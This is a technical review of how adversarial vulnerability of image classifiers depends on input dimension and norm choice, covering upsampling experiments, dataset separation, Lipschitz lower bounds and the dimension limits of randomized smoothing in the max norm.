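Training makes weights depend on each other, so the proof no longer applies. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues therefore enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 64, 128 and 256 pixels per side by copying pixels, and trained convolutional networks at each size. All the networks had the same number of parameters, and their filters covered the same part of the picture. The attack could change each value by 0.08% of the pixel range, about a fifth of one brightness level.

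√d is 8 times larger at the largest input size than at the smallest. Test accuracy did not depend on size, but the average ℓ1 norm of the loss gradient grew linearly with √d, and the share of predictions that the attack could change rose with it. With PGD attacks added to the training, the slope fell as the attacks got stronger, until the dependence on size disappeared. The networks then reached the same combinations of accuracy and vulnerability at every size.

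Accuracy began to fall at about the regularization strength where the dependence on input dimension had nearly disappeared. That strength was only about 0.0001 of the pixel range, far below the benchmark radii of 2/255 and 8/255. The experiment shows that mild regularization can remove the effect of copied pixels, but networks trained for the benchmark radii may behave differently.

During training, the gradient norms on training images fell and stopped depending on image size, even without regularization, while those on test images rose and kept growing as √d. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest that networks tend to revert to their initial gradients away from the training data.

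Gradient size matters for robustness only if gradients predict what an attack can do over a finite distance. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) disputes that they do, because it found more linear pieces along fast gradient sign directions than along random ones. But a path can cross many pieces with similar slopes. In Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, the average gradient norm almost determined how often an iterative attack succeeded, regardless of the training method. However, gradients at the original images were only about half as large as those between the images and their perturbed versions, so a linear estimate understates the damage.

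### Which radius to hold fixed

To first order, a perturbation changes the output by at most its radius times the dual norm of the gradient. At initialization, this maximum grows as √d, where d is the number of inputs, if the max-norm radius is fixed, but it does not grow if the Euclidean radius is fixed. A claim that vulnerability grows with dimension therefore needs to specify the norm and how the radius changes with d.

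Simon-Gabriel and colleagues hold the change per pixel fixed. If each of the d pixel values changes by t, the perturbation has max norm t, Euclidean norm t√d and ℓp norm t·d^(1/p). When perturbations are limited to these sizes, the maximum output change grows as √d in every ℓp norm. Fixing the change per pixel also keeps the ratio between the Euclidean norms of the image and the perturbation constant, because the average squared pixel value of natural images hardly depends on resolution.

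Under this rule, the usual Euclidean radius of 36/255 on CIFAR-10 becomes 72/255 at 64 × 64 and 252/255 at 224 × 224, which almost equals the radius of 1 that researchers use on ImageNet. Keeping 36/255 at 224 × 224 would limit the attacker to a perturbation one-seventh as large per pixel as on CIFAR-10.

*Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (2023) tested adversarially trained networks on images between 192 and 384 pixels wide. At a fixed max-norm radius, all of them were most robust at 256 or 288 pixels, above the resolution used for training. In the Euclidean norm, higher resolution improved robustness only marginally when the radius grew with image width. Neither result fits a simple rule that more pixels make a classifier weaker, though the networks were not retrained for each image size.

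### One image at two resolutions

Take the linear CIFAR-10 classifier with a Gaussian gradient from the previous section, scaled so that the gradient has Euclidean norm 1. Its distances to the boundary were 36/255 in the Euclidean norm and 0.81/255 in the max norm. Copying each value into a 2 × 2 block gives a 64 × 64 image with 12,288 inputs. Three classifiers for the larger image give exactly the original scores on every copied image:

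- One averages the four values in each block and applies the original weights, so each copy has a quarter of the original weight.
- Another reads one value from each block with its original weight and ignores the other three.
- A third splits each original weight at random among the four copies, so that the new weights look like independent Gaussian draws with half the original standard deviation. This is how weights scale under He initialization.

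| Classifier | Euclidean norm of gradient | ℓ1 norm of gradient | Euclidean distance | Max-norm distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 32 × 32 | 1 | 44 | 36/255 | 0.81/255 |
| Averages each block | 0.5 | 44 | 72/255 | 0.81/255 |
| Reads one value per block | 1 | 44 | 36/255 | 0.81/255 |
| Splits weights at random | 1 | 88 | 36/255 | 0.41/255 |

With random splitting, the max-norm distance halves while the Euclidean distance stays the same. The larger image therefore appears easier to attack at a fixed max-norm radius, but equally easy to attack at a fixed Euclidean radius. With averaging, the max-norm distance stays the same and the Euclidean distance doubles, so the larger image appears equally easy to attack at a fixed max-norm radius, but harder to attack at a fixed Euclidean radius.

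The classifiers differ only on images where copies of the same pixel have different values. Under random splitting, three quarters of the gradient's squared Euclidean norm lies in directions that make the copies differ. Averaging the weights within each block removes that part, which doubles both distances without changing the score of any image made by copying pixels.

Ordinary training does little to remove the gradient in directions along which the upsampled images never vary. In the first layer of a fully connected network, gradient descent only adds multiples of the training inputs to the weights, so the part of the random initial weights perpendicular to those inputs stays unchanged. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023) proves that two-layer networks trained on data from a subspace keep large gradients perpendicular to it,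 and that an attacker can use them. Starting from smaller weights or penalizing large ones reduces these gradients. This may explain why the upsampled CIFAR-10 networks kept their √d growth until Simon-Gabriel and colleagues regularized them, though the proof does not cover convolutional networks, which share weights across positions.

### Pixel count and image complexity

In *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) replaced each MNIST pixel with a b × b block of identical pixels to separate a dataset's limits from a particular network's failings. They proved that the Euclidean perturbation needed to fool every possible classifier grows by exactly a factor of b.

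In the example, averaging blocks turns a classifier for the small images into one for the large images, and its Euclidean distances grow by a factor of at least b. No large-image classifier can improve on the best small-image one by more than a factor of b, because an attacker can find a perturbation of the small image and copy it to the large one, which multiplies its Euclidean norm by b. Copying leaves the max norm unchanged, so the same reasoning gives a limit in the max norm that does not depend on b. The averaging classifier in the table has the right distances for both norms, and random splitting loses a factor of 2 in both.

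The experiments fit this account. With ordinary training, MNIST networks became easier to fool in the Euclidean norm as the images grew from 28 to 56 and 112 pixels per side. With adversarial training, the perturbation needed to fool them doubled at each step, as the theorem predicts for the best classifier.

Shafahi and colleagues then compared 56 × 56 MNIST, with 3,136 inputs, to CIFAR-10, with 3,072. Both have ten classes, but the CIFAR-10 network was far easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. Dimension cannot explain this gap, because the two datasets have nearly the same number of inputs. Shafahi and colleagues attribute much of it to image complexity, meaning how widely the images of a class spread through the space of possible images. The evidence for that explanation is weaker, because they did not measure the spread of either dataset, and the datasets also differ in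 how far apart their classes lie.

Their general theorem makes the role of spread precise. Suppose that pixel values lie between 0 and 1, that the probability density of a class never exceeds U, and that the classifier assigns at most half of the cube to that class. With the constant as Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, correct it, a random image of the class is misclassified or has an adversarial example within Euclidean distance ε with probability at least

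1 − U·exp(−πε²)/(2πε).

If ε grows as √d and U stays bounded, this probability approaches 1. But U need not stay bounded, because neighbouring pixels in larger images are more strongly correlated and the class fills a smaller share of the cube. The same formula applies to a max-norm radius. At 8/255 it gives 1 − 5.1·U, which is negative because U is at least 1, so the theorem provides no guarantee. Shafahi and colleagues show that some sets nearly match the bound, so a better proof could not remove this weakness in general.

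Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated how quickly the volume of real classes shrinks as d grows by fitting a box around each class. The volume was e^(−λd), with an average λ of 0.80 for 32 × 32 photographs of vegetable seeds and 2.91 at 96 × 96. The theorem is informative only if πε²/d exceeds λ, but the perturbations that fooled their networks had ε²/d below 0.001. The true volumes may be larger, because they had only 300 original photographs per class and made the rest by altering those, for example by rotating and cropping them. However, the estimated λ is hundreds of times larger than πε²/d.

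### Photographs at several resolutions

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues had enlarged small images by copying pixels, which adds no information. They repeated the experiment on a 12-class subset of ImageNet, this time shrinking 256 × 256 images, so that the larger versions contained more detail. Vulnerability again grew with image size. But the extra detail was useful once PGD training controlled the gradients, and this training gave better combinations of accuracy and robustness at high resolution than at low resolution.

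Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues ran a larger test with 192 networks. They shrank three datasets to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels per side: vegetable seeds (VegSeed), food photographs (Food-30) and AI-generated pictures labelled by the generator that made them (ResynthDB). At each size they trained four architectures, once each with no defence, adversarial training, JPEG compression and denoising. They used PGD to look for the smallest Euclidean perturbation of each image that changed the prediction, and recorded the mean squared change per input at which 90% of attacks succeeded.

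For the most robust network at each size, the mean squared change fell by a factor of about 6 to over 20 between 64 and 400 pixels per side, and they conclude that adversarial examples become easier to construct as dimension grows. But the mean squared change is the squared Euclidean norm divided by d, and d grew by a factor of 39. Multiplying by d and taking the square root gives the Euclidean distances.

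| Dataset | Fall in mean squared change, 64 to 400 | Euclidean distance at 64 | At 128 | At 256 | At 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 15× | 2.86 | 2.22 | 3.80 | 4.55 |
| Food-30 | 5.6× | 1.97 | 2.71 | 4.12 | 5.21 |
| ResynthDB | 22× | 0.93 | 1.36 | 1.13 | 1.25 |

The conclusion reverses for a fixed Euclidean radius, because the attacker needs a larger perturbation at 400 pixels than at 64 on all three datasets, and for each of the 16 combinations of architecture and defence on Food-30. On ResynthDB, however, seven of the 16 needed a smaller Euclidean perturbation at 400 pixels, so those networks became weaker under either rule. For an undefended ResNet-50, for example, the perturbation fell from 0.29 to 0.16. Recognizing an image generator probably depends on faint traces, many of which are lost when the picture is shrunk.

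Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether geometry, the data or the networks cause the fall in change per pixel. A 400 × 400 classifier could first shrink the image to 64 × 64 by averaging and then apply a 64 × 64 network. Averaging cannot increase the mean squared change, so this classifier would be at least as robust per pixel as the smaller network, though usually less accurate on clean images. Larger images therefore do not have to reduce robustness. The networks became less robust because they learned to use fine detail or kept gradients they did not need.

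## How far apart the data lie in each norm

The data also limit how robust any classifier can be. If two inputs with different labels are a distance D apart, their certified radii cannot add up to more than D, because otherwise some point on the line between them would need both labels. So if the closest differently labelled inputs are 2r apart, no classifier can have a certified radius above r at both. A simple classifier can reach r at every example, in any norm.

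### The nearest-example classifier

Give each class k the score

s_k(x) = −(distance from x to the nearest example of class k),

and predict the class with the highest score. To see that each score is 1-Lipschitz, let z be the example of class k nearest to x. By the triangle inequality, another input y is at most ‖x − z‖ + ‖x − y‖ away from z, so s_k(y) is at least s_k(x) − ‖x − y‖. Swapping x and y gives the same limit in the other direction. The argument uses nothing but the triangle inequality, which holds in every norm and every dimension.

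At an example of class c, the score for c is 0 and every other score is at most −2r, so the margin is at least 2r. A perturbation δ can shrink that margin by at most 2‖δ‖, so the prediction does not change if ‖δ‖ < r. The Euclidean certificate m/√2 does not apply here because, on the line between two examples, one score can fall at rate 1 while the other rises at rate 1, so the Euclidean Lipschitz constant of the whole score vector can be √2 or more.

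A classifier can be robust at the examples without having a finite Lipschitz constant. *Structural Robustness for Deep Learning Architectures* (2019) gives the case of two points a distance D apart and a function that jumps from one label to the other halfway between them. The function is robust within a radius of D/2 around each point, but its slope at the jump is infinite. A Lipschitz function can match that radius by changing gradually, but to output 0 at one point and 1 at the other, it needs a constant of at least 1/D, which is large when the points are close.

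### Measured separations

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured max-norm distances in four image datasets, with pixel values from 0 to 1. For each training image and each test image, they found the nearest training image with a different label. The table gives the smallest distances. Restricted ImageNet contains images from a subset of the ImageNet classes.

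| Dataset | Usual test radius | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training | Half the training distance | Half the training distance ÷ test radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.369 | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.106 | 3.4 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.047 | 1.5 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.090 | 18 |

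On all four datasets, the nearest-example classifier's max-norm radius therefore exceeds the usual test radius at every training image. The SVHN figure leaves out three of 73,257 training images: a duplicate pair with conflicting labels and one very noisy image. Restricted ImageNet had three duplicate pairs and two very noisy images.

Two images are far apart in the max norm if even one pixel value differs a lot. Any two CIFAR-10 images with different labels differ in some pixel value by at least 54 brightness levels, but so would almost any two images of random noise. The measurements rule out one obstacle to robustness, that images with different labels are too close together, but they don't show that the classes are easy to tell apart.

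Max-norm separations do not determine the Euclidean separation. On CIFAR-10, the Euclidean separation lies between 0.212 and √3,072 times that, or 11.8. Half the lower bound is 0.106, which is less than the usual Euclidean radius of 36/255 = 0.141.

Other kinds of data can be less well separated. *Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation* (2021) examined 13 other datasets and found that five contained examples with very similar features but different labels. Separating the classes in the worst of these would require removing 32% of the examples.

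### What a finite sample leaves open

Yang and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate classifier with robustness radius r exists if the classes are 2r apart. The proof uses the distance to every input a class could contain, but they measured only the images in the datasets. They acknowledge that unseen images of different classes could be closer, but argue that such images must be rare, since none turned up in the test sets.

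If the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images are independent draws, with 95% confidence at most 0.03% of new images lie closer than 0.220 to a differently labelled training image. This bound does not apply to the distance between two unseen images.

The table also does not show that the nearest-example classifier classifies new images correctly. Suppose a test image is a distance a from the nearest training image of its own class and b from the nearest one of any other class. The prediction is wrong if a exceeds b. Otherwise the margin is b − a, so the radius is (b − a)/2. The table gives a lower limit for b but no information about a. At b = 0.220, a radius of 8/255 would require a training image of the correct class that differs from the test image by at most 40 brightness levels in each of the 3,072 values.

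In Yang and colleagues' tests, the three most robust training methods left large gaps between training and test accuracy, both with and without attacks. Adding dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, narrowed the gaps for two of them. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also attributes the difficulty of robust classification to generalization, and emphasizes the amount of training data.

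### Corners of a cube

In Boolean data, every input value is 0 or 1, so each input is a corner of the d-dimensional unit cube. Two distinct corners that differ in k coordinates differ by exactly 1 in each, so their max-norm distance is 1 and their Euclidean distance is √k. The Euclidean distance between distinct corners therefore ranges from 1 to √d, while the max-norm distance is always 1.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the nearest-example classifier achieves a max-norm radius of 1/2 for any labelling in any dimension, but they also prove that standard networks with row-sum limits on their weights cannot exceed 1/(2d) on some of these datasets. The nearest-example classifier reaches 1/2 even for parity, where the label depends on whether the number of ones is odd or even, so flipping any single input changes it.

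Parity also shows that a converted radius can be much smaller than the true one. When every corner has a label, rounding each value of a point inside the cube to 0 or 1 gives the nearest corner in both norms. The Euclidean and max-norm classifiers therefore make the same predictions inside the cube, and each has a radius of 1/2 in its own norm. With 784 inputs, converting the Euclidean radius to the max norm gives 0.5/√784 ≈ 0.018. The true max-norm radius is 0.5, so the entire loss comes from the conversion. If the data instead consist of two corners, all zeros and all ones, the Euclidean radius is √d/2, which converts to 1/2 with no loss.

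Data can be perfectly separated and still have labels that can't be learned. If someone labels the corners at random, the training labels carry no information about the labels of the other corners. Wu, Huang and Zhang (2023) prove more generally, in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, that for some distributions, any algorithm that returns a function with a fixed Lipschitz constant of at least 1 needs a number of examples exponential in d to predict well.

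### When the best boundary depends on the norm

Rounding happens to be best in both norms, but the norms can conflict with just two points in the plane. If an example of class A is at (0, 0) and one of class B is at (2, 1), they are √5 ≈ 2.236 apart in the Euclidean norm and 2 apart in the max norm, so the best possible radii are 1.118 and 1.

| Boundary | Euclidean distance from each example | Max-norm distance from each example |
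|---|---|---|
| 2x₁ + x₂ = 2.5 | **1.118** | 0.833 |
| x₁ = 1 | 1 | **1** |

The slanted line is halfway between the points in the Euclidean norm and perpendicular to the line joining them. The vertical line is better in the max norm because an attacker gains nothing from changing x₂. Even a curved boundary cannot achieve both optimal radii. The point (1.1, 0.1) must be labelled A to achieve the optimal Euclidean radius, because its Euclidean distance from A's example is 1.105, but it must be labelled B to achieve the optimal max-norm radius, because its max-norm distance from B's example is 0.9.

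Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, studied two classes that lie on concentric spheres. They took the best boundary in a norm to be the set of points equally far from both classes. For radii 1 and 2, the Euclidean boundary is a sphere of radius 1.5, which is 0.5 from each class. To find a point on the max-norm boundary, they placed a cube so that one face touched the top of the inner sphere and the far corners touched the outer sphere. The centre of the cube is equally far from both spheres. With d inputs and a cube of half-width Δ, Pythagoras' theorem gives

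(d − 1)Δ² + (1 + 2Δ)² = 4.

Δ shrinks as 1/√d, where d is the input dimension, and is about 0.031 when d = 3,072. A Euclidean attacker starting at the top of the inner sphere can therefore reach the max-norm boundary with a perturbation of 0.031, compared with 0.5 for the Euclidean boundary. In the paper's experiments, networks trained for max-norm robustness also became easier to attack in the Euclidean norm as d grew.

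Khoury and Hadfield-Menell conclude that no single boundary can be optimal in every norm. The two-point example supports this, but the spheres do not, at least for the worst-case radius. The closest points on the two spheres are 1/√d apart in the max norm, so no boundary can guarantee a max-norm robustness radius above 0.5/√d. The sphere of radius 1.5 guarantees that much, because its Euclidean robustness radius is 0.5. On this dataset, choosing the max-norm boundary therefore reduces Euclidean robustness without improving the worst-case max-norm radius.

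*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) gives a distribution where the conflict is unavoidable. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals y with probability at least one half, and −y otherwise. Each of d weak features is Gaussian with mean yα/√d and standard deviation 1, where α is fixed.

- Predicting from the strong feature alone is robust to any max-norm perturbation below 1, but an ℓ1 perturbation of size 2 can reverse that feature.
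- Adding up the weak features withstands ℓ1 perturbations that grow as √d, but shifting each feature by 2α/√d reverses all their means. With α = 2 and 3,072 weak features, a max-norm perturbation of 0.072 lowers accuracy from 97.7% to 2.3%.

A classifier cannot resist both max-norm and ℓ1 attacks by combining the two kinds of feature. Suppose a max-norm attacker reverses the weak features of inputs labelled +1, while an ℓ1 attacker reverses the strong feature of inputs labelled −1. The two sets of attacked inputs then have the same distribution, so a classifier can label one set more accurately only by labelling the other less accurately. Its error, averaged over the two attacks, is at least 1/2, which is no better than always predicting the same class.

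Tramèr and Boneh extend the result to other pairs of dual norms, but it does not cover the Euclidean norm, which is its own dual. In that norm, reversing the strong feature takes a perturbation of size 2 and reversing the weak ones takes a perturbation of size 2α, so neither kind becomes more fragile as d grows. The result is also compatible with the separations measured in image datasets, because Gaussian classes overlap, with no positive distance between them.

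On MNIST and CIFAR-10, networks that Tramèr and Boneh trained against several attacks at once usually had 5–10 percentage points more error than networks trained against each attack alone. Part of this gap may come from the training method. On MNIST, training against ℓ1, ℓ2 and max-norm attacks together produced a network whose gradients were of little use to the attacks, and its accuracy fell to 52% under attacks that do not use gradients.

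### Fitting noisy labels with few parameters

The nearest-example classifier stores n examples of d values each, so it has about nd parameters. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, asked how small the Lipschitz constant can be with fewer. They assumed that labels contain noise and that the function fits the training data more closely than the noise would allow if it had learned only the true pattern. For a function with p parameters of reasonable size, they proved that the Euclidean constant is at least of order

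√(nd/p),

up to logarithmic factors. A constant of order 1 then requires about nd parameters, which is d times as many as fitting the labels alone would need.

The proof assumes isoperimetry, which means that any function with Euclidean constant L deviates from its average by t with probability at most about exp(−dt²/L²). If the labels are random signs, a given function must deviate from its average to be near both +1 and −1, so its chance of fitting all n labels is roughly exp(−nd/L²). A class with p parameters contains about e^p noticeably different functions, up to logarithmic factors. For one of them to fit, p must be at least about nd/L², which rearranges to the bound.

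The factor d in the bound depends on the scale of the inputs. Each input value is a 1-Lipschitz function of the whole input, so under isoperimetry its spread is about 1/√d, as for points on the unit sphere. But pixel values do not become less spread out as images grow. Multiplying every input by √d keeps the spread fixed as d grows and divides the Lipschitz constant by √d, which changes the bound from √(nd/p) to √(n/p).

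A lower bound on the Euclidean Lipschitz constant is also a lower bound on the max-norm constant, since ‖g‖₁ ≥ ‖g‖₂ for every gradient g. This step adds no factor of √d, because the two norms of g can be equal. Bubeck and Sellke expected some version of their law to hold in the max norm, and at a fixed pixel scale this argument gives a version with a lower bound of order √(n/p).

Wu and colleagues prove the same order directly, for any norm and any distribution of inputs within that norm's unit ball (in the max norm, the cube from −1 to 1). Their proof replaces isoperimetry with the fact that an L-Lipschitz function varies by at most L times the ball's diameter, so no d appears in the exponent. They also prove a bound of order n^(1/d), which holds for any number of parameters because n points in a ball cannot all be far apart.

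Two later papers extend these results. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (Peter, 2026) keeps the order √(nd/p) under weaker concentration assumptions and for some dependent data. It also notes that the law holds for other distances if Lipschitz functions concentrate in them, with d replaced by a number that describes the concentration. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) studies the loss under Euclidean attacks of radius ρ. It again obtains n^(1/d) over all functions with a given Lipschitz constant. Its bound for functions with small robust loss depends on ρ and weakens as ρ grows.

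| Source | Norm | Inputs | Order of the lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bubeck and Sellke | Euclidean | Isoperimetric, such as the unit sphere | √(nd/p) |
| Peter | Euclidean, or another distance with concentration | Weaker assumptions | √(nd/p) |
| Wu and colleagues | Any | Unit ball of the norm | √(n/p) |
| Wu and colleagues | Any | Unit ball of the norm | n^(1/d), for any p |
| More and colleagues | Euclidean | Bounded | n^(1/d) overall; depends on ρ for small robust loss |

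The n^(1/d) bound is very weak for images. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 inputs each, so n^(1/d) is 1.004, and doubling it would take about 2^3,072 times as many images.

The √(n/p) bound does not rule out functions that are smooth in the max norm and have far fewer than nd parameters. Suppose inputs are uniform on the cube from −1 to 1, and keep only the first k coordinates, where k is a few times log n. With high probability, every two examples differ by at least a fixed amount in one of these coordinates. A function with a small bump at each example can then fit any labels with a max-norm Lipschitz constant of order 1, using about n·log n parameters. If the function outputs −1 at one example and +1 at another, extra parameters cannot lower this constant below 1, because two points in the cube are at most 2 apart in the max norm. In the Euclidean norm, typical distances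 are of order √d, so the constant can fall further, to about 1/√d, but reaching that value takes nd parameters.

The available experiments used the max norm. Bubeck and Sellke compared their law with MNIST results in which robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters, or three per training image. Their law predicted 1 to 10 million parameters, even after they replaced the 784 pixels with an effective dimension between 15 and 150. They called the comparison highly speculative. On CIFAR-10, Wu and colleagues note that a network with a million parameters, or 20 per training image, can fit the training images robustly. That is far fewer than nd, the number of images times the input dimension, which is 154 million.

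## Randomized smoothing and its dimension limit in the max norm

A network can fit its training images robustly without anyone being able to prove it. Randomized smoothing classifies an input by majority vote over noisy copies of it, and this vote comes with a proof of robustness whatever the underlying classifier's architecture. The certified radius is usually Euclidean, so converting it to the max norm again divides it by √d. Cohen and colleagues, who proved the Euclidean certificate in 2019, suspected that other kinds of noise would give similar guarantees in other norms. Several theorems now put strict limits on the guarantees that smoothing can give in the max norm.

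### From votes to a radius

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, start from a trained base classifier f and a noise level σ. They certify an image in four steps:

1. Make 100 copies of the image and add independent Gaussian noise, with mean zero and standard deviation σ, to every input value. Classify the copies with f and note the most common class.
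2. Classify 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count how often f returns that class.
3. From the count, compute a lower bound p on the probability of that class, using a method that overstates the probability at most 0.1% of the time.
4. If p is above 1/2, certify the Euclidean radius σΦ⁻¹(p). Otherwise, abstain.

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is at most z, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33, so with σ = 0.25, a class that wins 99% of the vote gets a radius of 0.58. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, p is only 0.99993, so the radius is at most 3.81σ.

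### The Lipschitz constant of the vote

Let p(x) now be the exact probability that f returns a given class on a noisy copy of x. Salman and colleagues prove that Φ⁻¹(p(x)) has a Euclidean Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ, even if f jumps between classes and so has no finite Lipschitz constant.

For the proof, set σ = 1 and let η be the noise. The slope of p(x) in a unit direction u equals the average of u·η over all noise, with u·η replaced by zero for noisy copies that f does not assign to the class. For a fixed vote share p, this average is largest when the class contains the copies with the largest u·η. The class then fills a half-space with its boundary perpendicular to u, and the slope is φ(Φ⁻¹(p)), where φ is the Gaussian density. By the chain rule, the slope of Φ⁻¹(p(x)) is the slope of p(x) divided by φ(Φ⁻¹(p)), so it is at most 1. For noise with standard deviation σ, the bound becomes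 1/σ.

If the winning class has vote share p, it keeps its majority until Φ⁻¹ of its share falls from Φ⁻¹(p) to Φ⁻¹(1/2) = 0. That takes a perturbation of length at least σΦ⁻¹(p), which is therefore the certified radius. Salman and colleagues also bound the slope of p(x) directly, without Φ⁻¹, but that version never certifies a radius above 0.63σ, even for a unanimous vote.

In the max norm, the Lipschitz constant of Φ⁻¹(p(x)) can be as large as √d/σ. A half-space classifier reaches this value if its boundary weights every input equally, but its constant is only 1/σ if the boundary depends on a single input. Both classifiers can have the same vote share, so a certificate based only on the vote share must use the larger constant. With Gaussian noise, the best max-norm radius such a certificate can give is therefore the Euclidean radius divided by √d.

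### Noise shaped like a cube

Uniform noise on a cube, with each value drawn independently between −r and r, matches the shape of max-norm perturbations, but it can certify a radius of at most about 1.39r/d. If an attacker raises every input by ε, the shifted noise cube overlaps the original in a fraction (1 − ε/2r)^d of its volume, and the certificate needs an overlap of more than half even when the vote is unanimous.

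This radius shrinks as 1/d, faster than 1/√d. On CIFAR-10, cube noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 per value certifies a max-norm radius of at most 0.1/255. Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation certifies 5.4/255 for a class with 99% of the vote.

In *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020) derived the best noise shape for each norm when the winning class has barely more than half the vote, comparing noise distributions whose high-density regions have equal volumes. The best shape is a ball against Euclidean attacks and a cube against ℓ1 attacks. Against max-norm attacks it is a complicated polytope, formed by adding line segments along all the vectors with entries ±1. This polytope is close to a ball in high dimensions.

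Their experiments are consistent with this. Smoothing with cube-shaped noise certified 18% of CIFAR-10 images against ℓ1 attacks of radius 4, compared with 3% for Laplace noise, the earlier standard choice. Ball-shaped noise did better than cube-shaped noise against max-norm attacks.

### Why independent noise cannot avoid the loss

*Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar et al., 2020) studies noise whose entries are drawn independently from one distribution. It proves for a large class of such distributions that the largest certifiable ℓp radius shrinks with the input dimension d as 1/d^(1/2 − 1/p) when p is above 2. In the max norm, the rate is 1/√d.

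Suppose each noise entry has mean zero and standard deviation σ. Let the base classifier average all the input values and return class A if that average is less than t above its value for the original image.

The average of the noise has a standard deviation of only σ/√d, because most of the noise cancels. Cantelli's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity lies far to one side of its mean, shows that A wins at least a share p of the vote if

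t = √(p/(1 − p)) · σ/√d.

An attacker who raises every input by ε raises the average by ε. If ε is larger than t + σ/√d, class A now needs the average noise to be more than one standard deviation below its mean. By the same inequality, that happens less than half the time, so A loses its majority. A certificate based on a vote share of p therefore cannot exceed

(1 + √(p/(1 − p))) · σ/√d.

For p = 0.99, this is 10.9σ/√d, compared with 2.33σ/√d for Gaussian noise. The gap closes as d grows, because the average of many independent values is nearly Gaussian. For any fixed noise distribution with finite variance, the limit therefore tends to σΦ⁻¹(p)/√d, the converted Gaussian radius.

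### Correlated noise

This argument might not apply to noise with correlated entries. For example, noise that brightens or darkens all pixels together would hide a brightness attack and leave the details of the picture clear, but it would not hide an attack with a different pattern of signs. With four inputs, the patterns (1, 1, 1, 1), (1, −1, 1, −1), (1, 1, −1, −1) and (1, −1, −1, 1) are perpendicular to one another. Scaled by ε, each has max norm ε and Euclidean length 2ε, so the noise has to hide four directions.

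Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, prove this for any noise distribution. They require that, for every base classifier, a class leading by more than a share δ of the vote keeps its lead under every perturbation of max norm at most ε.

- Shifting the noise by an allowed perturbation can then change the probability of any event by at most δ. If some event changed by more, someone could build a base classifier from it whose prediction flips.
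- Along a single direction, noise that changes this little when shifted by a length ℓ must be spread over a range of order ℓ, because no interval of length ℓ can hold more than δ of the probability.
- At least d/2 perpendicular sign patterns exist for every d, each with a Euclidean length of order ε√d. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared spreads add up, so the total variance is at least of order d · ε²d.

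The average variance per input must therefore be at least ε²d(1 − δ)/(800δ²). Blum and colleagues conclude that dividing a Gaussian radius by √d is an almost optimal way to certify max-norm robustness by smoothing.

This holds for the growth with d, but the constant is loose. With ε = 8/255 and δ = 0.5 on CIFAR-10, the formula requires an average standard deviation of at least 0.087, while Gaussian noise needs 2.58. The proof therefore allows correlated noise about 30 times weaker than Gaussian noise, but it doesn't show that such noise exists.

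### What counts as useful smoothing

Smoothing with enormous noise makes every prediction stable, because the classifier then gives nearly the same answer everywhere. A limit on the radius needs a condition that rules this out. Yang and colleagues' theorem requires "non-trivial accuracy", which means only that for any two inputs at least a distance 1 apart, some base classifier has vote shares that differ by at least a fixed amount. Otherwise, the noise makes the two inputs statistically indistinguishable.

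Under that condition, they prove that a vote share slightly above 1/2 certifies an ℓp radius of at most order

min(1, d^(1/p − 1/2)).

The limit is constant for p up to 2, shrinks as d^(−1/4) for p = 4 and as 1/√d for the max norm. It applies even if the noise distribution changes from one input to another, and Gaussian noise achieves it in every ℓp norm, up to a constant.

For CIFAR-10, 1/√3,072 is 0.018, or about 4.6/255. The theorem leaves the constant unspecified, so certified radii can exceed this value. For example, Salman and colleagues certify 16% of CIFAR-10 test images at a Euclidean radius of 2.25, which converts to a max-norm radius of 10.4/255.

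| Source | Noise allowed | Condition | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | Independent, identically distributed entries | Fixed noise distribution per input | Max-norm radius of order 1/√d |
| Blum and colleagues | Any noise added to the input | Certificate holds for every base classifier | Variance per input of at least order dε² |
| Yang and colleagues | Any noise, even if it varies with the input | Inputs a distance 1 apart stay distinguishable | Max-norm radius of order 1/√d |

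Yang and colleagues' accuracy condition is quite demanding in the max norm, although they call it very mild. Two images are a distance 1 apart if a single pixel value is 0 in one and 1 in the other, and an image classifier rarely needs to tell such images apart. With Gaussian noise, the condition stops σ from growing with d. Without the condition, σ could grow as √d, and the max-norm radius would not shrink as d grows.

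Blum and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 48 and 64 pixels per side and raised σ in proportion, from 0.12 to 0.18 and 0.24. The certified accuracy curves were similar at all three sizes. Blum and colleagues take this as evidence that the max-norm radius is proportional to σ/√d. It also means that the extra inputs did not lower certified accuracy here, because the enlarged images could tolerate more noise.

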